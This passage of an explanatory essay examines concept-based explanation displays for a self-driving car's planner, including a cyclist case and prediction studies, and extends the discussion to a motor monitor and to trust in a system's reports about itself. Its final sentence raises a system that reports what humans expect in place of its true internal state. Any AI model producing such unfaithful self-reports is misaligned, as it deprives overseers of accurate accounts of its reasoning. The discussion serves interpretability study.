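A test near a passenger pick-up area came closer to confirming one. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that the car kept stopping there while the concept "close to another vehicle" was strongly active. When the driver changed the suspected cause, the car's position relative to the parked cars, the activation fell and the car drove on.

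In the most worrying case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but only because a separate emergency system stopped it. The safety driver had assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. In fact, the cyclist concept was almost inactive, and further analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. Knowing this, the driver could slow down or take control earlier near cyclists.

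The researchers also tested whether the display helps people predict what a car will do, using recordings of real driving in Las Vegas in larger online studies with both experts and members of the public. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions, but gives no figures. According to Centrum.cz, they helped most when the car behaved counterintuitively. Better predictions show that the display is useful, but not that its signals are named accurately, because people could also predict well from a signal with a misleading name.

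That possibility matters because the design ensures that the score called "approaching stopped vehicle" influences the path, but not that the score responds to stopped vehicles and nothing else. Detection was weaker for the bicycle concept than for others. A low score could therefore mean either that the planner had not represented the cyclist or that CW-Net had failed to detect the planner's representation, and distinguishing the two required the further analysis.

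People also chose all of the concepts in advance. This suits driving, where most of what matters already has a name. A motor monitor built the same way could show "hot bearing" and "loose bolt", but it would have no entry for a tremor that nobody had identified. The system would have to ignore the tremor or let it influence a concept with a familiar name, which would mislead the engineer. Developers could add a concept called "unfamiliar pattern", so that she would at least know when to look at the recording.

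### Two kinds of trust

At the traffic cone, the display's "stopped vehicle" was wrong about the road but apparently right about what the planner had registered. A driver could look through the windscreen to see whether a car was ahead, but needed the display to find out why their own car had stopped. The label helped explain the stop even though it was wrong about the road. The car responded correctly to the cyclist, but that was not evidence that the planner had registered the person on the bicycle.

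The engineer should keep separate records of the system's claims about the motor and its claims about itself. If 59 warnings about bearings have come true, she has good reason to act on the next one. But she still doesn't know whether the system based them on the motor's heat, tremor or age, so its statement "I based this on the tremor" needs a separate test. She could filter the tremor out of the sensor data and see whether the warning disappears. If it does, she has evidence that the tremor influenced the warning, but not that the bearing is cracking.

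The two kinds of trust become linked when she has no independent way to check the bearing. Her only reason to believe the warning is then that the system represents the motor correctly and reports what it represents. If its representation is right 95% of the time and its report matches the representation 90% of the time, both conditions hold in

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

of cases, assuming that the two kinds of failure are independent. She could estimate those percentages only from motors that people were able to check, and a human simulator would do as well on those motors as a direct translator.
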